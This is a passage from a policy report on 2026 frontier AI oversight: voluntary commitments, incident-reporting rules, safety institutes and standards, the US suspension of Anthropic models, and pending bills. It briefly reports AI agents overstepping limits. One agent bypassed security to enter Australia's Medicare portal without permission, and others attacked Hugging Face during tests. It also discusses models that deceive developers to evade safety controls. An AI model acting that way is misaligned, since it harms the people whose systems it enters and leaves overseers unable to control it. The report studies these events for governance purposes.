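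Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked more closely at an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting their weights. The researchers broke the commitments down into specific actions and searched for public evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

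Those zeros don't distinguish careless companies from discreet ones. The researchers could give credit only for what a company made public, and a company that guards its weights well has a decent reason not to explain how. An auditor with access to confidential records could tell the difference, which is the best argument for the Illinois audit. The public would learn less from the audit than from a published report, but somebody independent would have checked the company's security.

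On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies but xAI had also made the earlier commitments. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. An external auditor would be an improvement on 2023, when companies mostly vouched for their own compliance. But a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty, and given the earlier record, it would be surprising if all six kept every promise without the risk of a penalty.

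All these audits check whether a company published its results, but seldom how hard it looked for faults. If two developers have identical models, one might make 2,000 attempts to break the safeguards and report 40 successes, while the other makes 100 attempts and reports 2. The safeguards fail at the same rate, but a reader who sees only the number of faults will think the second model is 20 times safer. A developer that makes no attempts will have no faults to report. Reporting rules avoid the queues that government testing can create, but the reports can be no more thorough than the developer's own search.

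### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without permission. It bypassed security restrictions to do so, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the Australian authorities on 10 September.

Australia heard about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI took between one and three months to notice it, then another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A legal deadline can shorten only the second delay, because the deadline in each of these laws runs from when the developer learns of the incident. Under a 72-hour rule, Australia would have heard at least a week sooner. To shorten the first delay, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better.

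Even the second delay might have been lawful in California. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. It also lists harm from a "catastrophic risk", which La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains as roughly 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls can also qualify. An agent that reads records it has no right to see but hurts nobody probably meets none of these tests. Any report would have gone to an office in Sacramento, which would not by itself have warned anyone in Canberra.

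These definitions suit a law about catastrophes, but they miss the smaller failures that might give warning of one. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses because there are many more of them than crashes, and the same is likely true of AI agents.

American agencies have since offered a broader definition, the "SI control incident", in ten voluntary practices that CAISI and two partners published in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break the limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone is hurt. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If a criminal tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. This exclusion helps researchers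 who study what agents do unprompted, but it leaves out incidents that may harm victims just as much.

On that definition the Medicare breach would almost certainly count, as would AISI's accident in July. But The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies only ask organisations to share such events voluntarily with CAISI and the National Security Agency, on top of any reports the law already requires. The United States therefore requires reports on a narrower range of events than it requests.

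Britain may go further. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the Australian case on 12 October 2026 in a speech about preparing for incidents with AI agents. He also announced changes to a cybersecurity bill already under way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, these would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. The government hasn't settled many of the details, and much will depend on which organisations have to report.

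### How institutes feed standards

Someone had to define a control incident before any law could require developers to report one. Safety institutes are well placed to do this work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies drew partly on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models, and that members of a NIST consortium commented on the text. In July 2026 NIST also began a programme that tests models on data hidden from developers, which may address the old worry that publishing a test invites cheating.

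Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, made the general case for involving the institutes in international standards work. They have technical staff, already work with one another, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together. Because they are part of government, they also have credibility that an industry group lacks.

The established way to set an international standard is through two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI gives each national delegation an equal vote and works on what its members propose. Most of its standards are behind a paywall. It typically revises a standard every five years, which is far too slow for any standard that specifies a test, since models became too capable for AISI's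 expert-level hacking challenges in about one year.

Fort compared three groups of countries that might write standards instead or as well. She judged each group on how well it could keep up with AI, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it had.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
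| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide membership of the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

Fort's ratings are judgements, but the pattern is plausible because a group small enough to move quickly leaves out countries whose agreement it will later want. She proposed using all three, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent.

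The international network of institutes comes closest to her first group. It has ten members, including Kenya, and published its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide came some twenty months after the network's first meeting, which is quicker than a five-year revision, though developers released several generations of models in the meantime. AISI also contributes through the ISO and IEC committee, the G7 and G20, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a register of AI policies.

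Standards set through so many routes may conflict. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns of a patchwork of overlapping tests, with Japan leading a G7 project, the EU hoping its AI Act will become a global benchmark, and the United States building a classified one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the American plan one agency would both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

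On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published three weeks later by the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains what the institute will contribute. AISI thinks models have become too capable for several of the practices companies use to control them, and that some risks now appear during development, before there is a finished product to test. It wants to work out better practices with developers and bodies such as CAISI. It says these practices "could later inform formal technical standards", but that it does not seek to mandate anything.

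The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had recommended much the same division of labour, with AISI advancing the science of testing, promoting international standards and supporting outside assessors. It opposed turning AISI into a regulator. Qazinform reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has gone further and urged governments to introduce binding rules as well as common standards.

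AISI's caution has a scientific basis as well as a political one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that specialists lack a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models, and that developers' practices often fit badly with established risk management or even undermine it. It separates problems where nobody yet knows the answer from other kinds, such as clashes with existing frameworks. A standards committee can address a clash, but if it writes a rule where nobody knows the answer, it will lock in a guess that companies then spend money complying with.

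An institute could now set a standard for reporting how many attempts developers made to break a safeguard, how many tokens they allowed and whether they switched off their filters. This would let readers tell a thorough search from a superficial one, and it would not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

Such a standard can have some effect without a new law. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use national and international standards. If a company writes there that it follows AISI's or CAISI's practice and then ignores it, California can seek a penalty. But a company can avoid committing to either institute's practice by writing that it follows something else.

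## The United States in 2026: holding models back, and the bills that followed

The state reporting laws give no official the power to hold back a model. In June 2026 the federal government held back models from two leading developers by using export controls against Anthropic and making a request to OpenAI. President Trump signed an executive order the same month that disclaimed any new power to license AI. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that range from compulsory government reviews before release to an emergency stop afterwards.

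### The voluntary order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, but Trump abandoned it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

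The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the scheme in these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
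3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before the public can use it. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

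The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a consultative role in designing the scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST when deciding which models the scheme covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes having an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as a significant choice. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking that it can't share. But the NSA also wants to use the models. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

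Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Another clause preserves any authority that the law already gives to government departments, such as the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The order therefore neither created nor removed any power to block a model.

The Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in the scheme. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Ropes & Gray worried that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could come to feel obligatory to companies, which happened within the month.

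### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter telling Anthropic that it would need a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter", which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. The firm says that applying export controls to AI models, and to access to them, is unprecedented.

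The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night.

Export controls were poorly suited to the danger. They make sense if the main fear is that a foreign government will get hold of a model, but an American criminal who uses the model to break into a hospital's network is as dangerous as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the letter would have left every American user with access and locked out some of the company's own engineers. The most likely explanation for the choice is that Commerce already had this power and could use it the same day.

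The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so the public can't read its reasons. Anthropic said only that the government cited "national security authorities". The best public evidence of danger came from AISI's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April. CAISI also seems to have tested the model that Commerce blocked, a few days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do.

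Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick signed the letter but apparently had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with the company to restore access.

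Commerce first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, Mayer Brown reports. It ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI also limited a release before the end of the month. According to *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, GPT-5.6 first went to only a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers instead of models, had left the White House by then. The administration later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in this decision too.

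OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request. But it received the request soon after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, and it could reasonably expect the same treatment if it refused. OpenAI did not refuse, so nobody knows whether the request was really voluntary.

The government completed the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official said talks on the next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, the government had already delayed models of the kind the framework covers.

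### How CAISI lost its place

CAISI had been losing influence since the spring. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the government had banned from the Pentagon in February, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. The people who appointed Burns presumably knew he had worked there, though a regulator's past employment can be a fair concern.

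Accounts differ on how much work CAISI did after Anthropic announced Mythos. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period and could not communicate with other agencies. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it had carried on testing frontier models as before. Both accounts could be accurate if the order covered only some of the work or had ended by the time the two people spoke. In either case, officials who needed technical advice in June got little from the government's own specialists.

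The administration's decision in June to stop CAISI from publishing assessments probably did more damage than the removal in May of its announcement about testing agreements. If CAISI had been allowed to publish what it found in Fable, outsiders could have judged whether the suspension was reasonable, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same fault.

Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may mean that CAISI found fewer, though it may have found weaknesses that the companies weren't allowed to describe. CAISI does have talented staff, including its head of safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

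Neither developers nor other officials have to listen to it. But AISI has influence even though it also has no legal power over developers, so politics explains the difference at least as much as law does.

A law could at least make CAISI harder to ignore or abolish. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That is below IFP's bare minimum of $26 million a year, but according to Transformer, a House rule on spending prevented lawmakers from going higher. An earlier and much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting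 growth may conflict with safety.

### A licence with no stated requirements

Ball's central criticism is that the voluntary order had in practice created a compulsory licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thought even the administration didn't know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the general release of a model as capable as Mythos, and that until it knew, it would refuse every developer that asked.

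He expected this to last. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI, and any eventual standard might be classified. Models were also changing so quickly that a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September.

He also argued that the delays carried several costs:

- Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay takes away some of their best earning time.
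- Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and a rule that limited frontier models to a hundred or so customers could leave them with far too much capacity.
- Anthropic had released Fable with very tight safeguards and could have learned from its users which ones to loosen or improve, but a suspended model has no users.
- If only the government and a few large companies can use the best models, people who already have a lot of power will gain more.

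The first of these depends on whether the government treats competitors alike. Suppose a model earns well for 180 days before a rival's next model overtakes it. An 18-day suspension removes a tenth of that period if the rival keeps to its schedule. If the government also delays the rival by 18 days, the model still gets its full 180 days, starting 18 days later. In June the government acted against one company at a time, without a published rule, so neither company could know whether its competitor would face the same delay.

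Ball may have a conflict of interest. His essay includes a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests some connection with a company whose model the government was holding back. But readers don't need to trust him to take his complaint about missing criteria seriously, because the government could have answered it by publishing any criteria it had.

He also accepted that the danger was real. He had warned about catastrophic risks while working at the White House, and he agreed with the administration that something had to be done. He blamed the scramble partly on officials and allies who had spent the previous year playing down the risks. A draft executive order that leaked about seven months earlier had called those risks a "purely speculative suspicion".

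There is a fair case for what the government did. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and AISI's tests had since supported that caution. If officials saw secret evidence in June of a near-term danger, waiting for Congress to write a law would have been reckless. A temporary stop was also easy to reverse.

The events of June also support an argument for stopping dangerous models after release instead of requiring approval before it. Anthropic was able to switch off both models within hours of the directive because they ran on servers it controlled. When models are hosted this way, a government that discovers a danger late can still act quickly.

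Nobody outside the government can test its case, which weakens it. If Commerce had evidence of serious danger on 12 June, something should have changed by 30 June, such as the models' safeguards or the defences of likely victims. If nothing changed, either the danger was never serious enough to justify the suspension or it remained when the models came back. With a written criterion, the government would have had to say which of these was true.

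These few weeks are reasonably good evidence of the harm gatekeeping does when there are no published criteria. Anthropic lost its newest products without knowing in advance what would have kept them on the market, and it got them back with help from two of the most powerful people in Washington. A small developer would probably have had no such help. The episode is very poor evidence about licensing with clear rules, because in June the government had none of the known tests, graded outcomes or expert agency that the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Anthropic reached a similar view. EIN Presswire quotes it as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

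### What the bills and proposals would do

Leaders in the field have proposed several processes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours an agency like those that oversee aviation, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called for approval like that for new drugs. The aviation and drug comparisons imply different burdens. A drug company must show in patient trials that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. An aviation authority also certifies designs in advance, but it relies heavily on investigating accidents and near misses, and it can ground aircraft already in service.

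In Congress, the American AI Security Act comes closest to proposing approval before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, relies on private auditors and an emergency power. The same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

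Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have also been negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms of the senators' bill, based on a Reuters report. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has written a framework that includes a duty to report incidents.

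| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | By when | Who is exempt | If the government misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The NSA | The government, if the developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Models outside a definition that Commerce would write | The developer may release the model |
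| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Private verifiers with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Verifiers have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk | Developers that train no model above 10²⁶ operations | The model stays available, since release needs no approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The main duties concern shutdown, not tests | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | Companies that do not develop advanced AI | The model stays available |
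| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators that register with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Models below the frontier | The model stays available |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Disputed | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unsettled in September | All but the most advanced models | Unsettled in September |
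| Cantwell's framework | The incident duty involves no tests | Nobody, under the incident duty | Developers report promptly | Incidents that are not material | Does not arise |

Only the American AI Security Act clearly makes every covered model wait for a government review. Most of the other bills leave a model on the market unless somebody finds a serious danger and acts on it.

### A review with a time limit

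Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would give the NSA its model before the first release, along with details of its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

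The time limit addresses part of Ball's criticism. A developer would wait at most 60 days and receive recommendations it could act on, but 60 days is still a third of a 180-day earning period. The bill also gives the NSA considerable discretion over what to recommend, so the bill's value to developers would depend on how clearly Commerce wrote the regulations.

If the NSA failed to finish in time, the developer could go ahead. If the NSA could complete 12 reviews a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight would go on sale without a finished review. If a missed deadline meant refusal, those eight would wait and the queue would grow by eight every year. Letting them through protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means Congress could undo the law by underfunding the reviewers. A developer that expected a harsh review would have a reason to submit its model when the NSA was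 busiest.

The same problem would arise if a test site had to close. If the NSA paused its riskiest tests for two months, as AISI did after its July accident, a developer that submitted a model at the start of the pause could release it without the most important tests.

The bill also requires a review after any substantial modification, which could add a lot of work. If 10 developers each release one new model and two substantial updates a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews instead of 10.

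### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach. Each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The auditor would judge whether the company was reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level and could see unredacted records at any time, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

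Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the act is aimed at developers with revenue above $50 million and counts those above $5 billion as very large. If so, a company with $4 billion in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to retain a verifier. PolicyRisk also says the act defines a catastrophic risk using much the same figures as California: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

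If the Commerce Secretary found that a developer's activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend or restrict it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the power would cover developing a model and using it internally as well as releasing it. This is an advantage over a review before release, which would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they were taking part in OpenAI's own tests.

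The bill also leaves room for testing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to somebody mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, a company that sent a model to CAISI or METR for testing could trigger the duties that come with a release. A model deceiving its developer also does not by itself count as a safety incident if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, so the bill doesn't penalise companies for testing for deception.

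Anthropic's draft uses similar figures but would make it harder to stop a model. It would require a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Commerce would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to issue the order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Under these terms, Lutnick could not have done what he did on 12 June by letter alone. The company has an obvious interest in that restriction, but a court hearing would also have put the evidence before a judge.

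A judge would still have to decide how likely the harm must be, because the terms that CNA reports specify only its size. Suppose experts think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model will cause $20 billion of damage within a month. The possible damage is far above the $1 billion limit, but the expected damage is only $200 million. The government and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether this is a "risk of more than US$1 billion". Experts might also disagree about the probability, as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

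Anthropic's plan would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient, and Hassabis's industry-funded body might face similar pressure. Charging every developer a fixed fee and letting the government assign the evaluators would reduce the problem.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also much weaker than the aviation model Amodei favours. Regulators must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but the proposal would let developers release a new model without certification.

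The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would intervene later still, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The order must be proportionate to the incident and could include shutting the system down. This power would be useless against a single catastrophic attack that was over before anyone noticed it, but it could help with agents that keep spreading or attacking, provided the off switch still worked. The bill's requirement to maintain an off switch is probably more valuable than the power to issue orders, because a developer can build and test a shutdown procedure before an emergency.

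### Other bills in the queue

Some proposals would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, their definition includes the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Several models on the market can already do some of both, so a court that treated either ability as sufficient would have to find existing products illegal. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

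Other proposals would not restrict releases. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lead a process to test and verify models, which would give NIST a more secure role. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also from Gottheimer and Lawler, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Two other bills would let people sue when an agent hacks them. Cantwell's incident duty would cover lost control of agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. It would include some of the smaller failures that California's definitions miss, and it would not require agreement on how much danger justifies stopping a model.

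The Senate draft would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block certain models. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests. Stan reports that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

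### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about frontier models.

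Democrats cannot make law with these majorities alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto whatever passes. WLRN reports that he has used the word "hoax" to dismiss the warnings that AI will take over. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

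Republican support is therefore valuable, and the FRONTIER Act may be losing some of it. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which the technology industry wanted. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. The new version would also require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

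Obernolte had hoped to move faster. In September he spoke of a hearing on the act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He and Trahan had split their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act into 11 bills so that fewer committees would consider each one. The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of the bills by mid-September.

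Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI and made independent evaluation one of his priorities. Some incoming committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there because it would take work away from them. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". But he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, where the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and his own talks with Klobuchar already overlap.

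## Whether oversight deters research: evidence from AI and other regulated fields

Most of the bills before Congress would put their main duties on a few large developers and leave universities and start-ups alone. But many researchers study or build on models that large developers release, so a law that made those developers more cautious could also hold back research elsewhere.

### Four ways to deter research

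Oversight can deter research by raising its cost, delaying it, leaving people unsure what the rules require, or cutting researchers off from the models they work with. The size of each effect depends largely on the role a government gives its institute.

| Route | Testing by agreement | Reporting requirement | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Staff time to support the testers, which the developer can stop spending by withdrawing | Staff to write and check reports, plus an auditor's fees in Illinois | Much the same work, plus any further evidence the authority wants |
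| Delay | Only if the developer chooses to wait for results | None before release | Every covered model waits for a decision |
| Uncertainty | Slight, since the developer can refuse | Moderate if the law leaves terms such as "discover" undefined | Severe if the authority publishes no criteria |
| Loss of access | A developer may restrict a model after seeing the results | A developer may keep a model private to avoid publishing its faults | The authority can keep a model from everyone |

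Direct costs are proportionally largest for small companies. Suppose reporting takes five staff who each cost $300,000 a year. The total of $1.5 million is less than 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 15 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as most of the 2026 proposals do.

Academics rarely have to file reports or seek approval, so the main risk to their research is losing access to models. When Commerce's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable in June, a university group halfway through an experiment on it would have had to wait 18 days or start again with another model. Developers can disrupt research in the same way when they retire old models for commercial reasons, and they usually don't bring those models back.

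### Whom a compute threshold reaches

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. To see who could reach it, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. That speed is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours, at a cost of some $140 million. A developer with 25,000 of these chips would need nearly four months. The same method gives the cost of reaching other thresholds.

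| Threshold | Where it comes from | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | The three state laws | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²³ | President Biden's order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 69,000 | $140,000 |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments, so the real costs are higher. Hardly any university group could spend $14 million on one model, let alone $140 million, but a biology laboratory with a good grant could afford $140,000. Whether a threshold exempts academics therefore depends on how high lawmakers set it. Biden's order required only reports, but an approval rule with the same biological threshold could have made a university wait for permission.

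A fixed threshold also reaches more people as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $17 million after six years. California's SB 1047 guarded against this by covering only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. A later legislature could still have lowered either figure, so people who worry that such rules will gradually expand have a point, whatever the original figures were.

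The larger objection is that academics and start-ups depend on models from companies above the threshold. A group that adapts a released model for medical research may spend a few thousand dollars on computing, but the model's developer spent many millions. If that developer stopped releasing weights, the group's exemption would be of little use.

### The letters about SB 1047

This indirect effect was at the centre of the dispute over SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe risks and take reasonable precautions. According to *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, a developer could have been liable for damages under the bill only if all of these were true:

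1. The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million of damage, through means such as a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, or did some equally grave harm.
2. Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.
3. A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have enabled the same harm.
4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

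About 80 academics signed, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with many doctoral students. They pointed out that no model at the time was large enough to meet the second condition. They also thought liability would encourage research into safety methods, because the bill let developers choose how to test and developers would want to keep up with best practice.

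The opposing *Open Letter* said that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. Most of its 228 signatories were founders, investors or company staff, but some were academics, such as Yann LeCun of New York University, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the bill would kill the open-source development that AI research, including safety research, needs. An Nvidia scientist said that people who build open models rely on large organisations to release pre-trained ones, and that the bill would make those releases too risky. The head of a health-care start-up said that his company could not do its work without open models.

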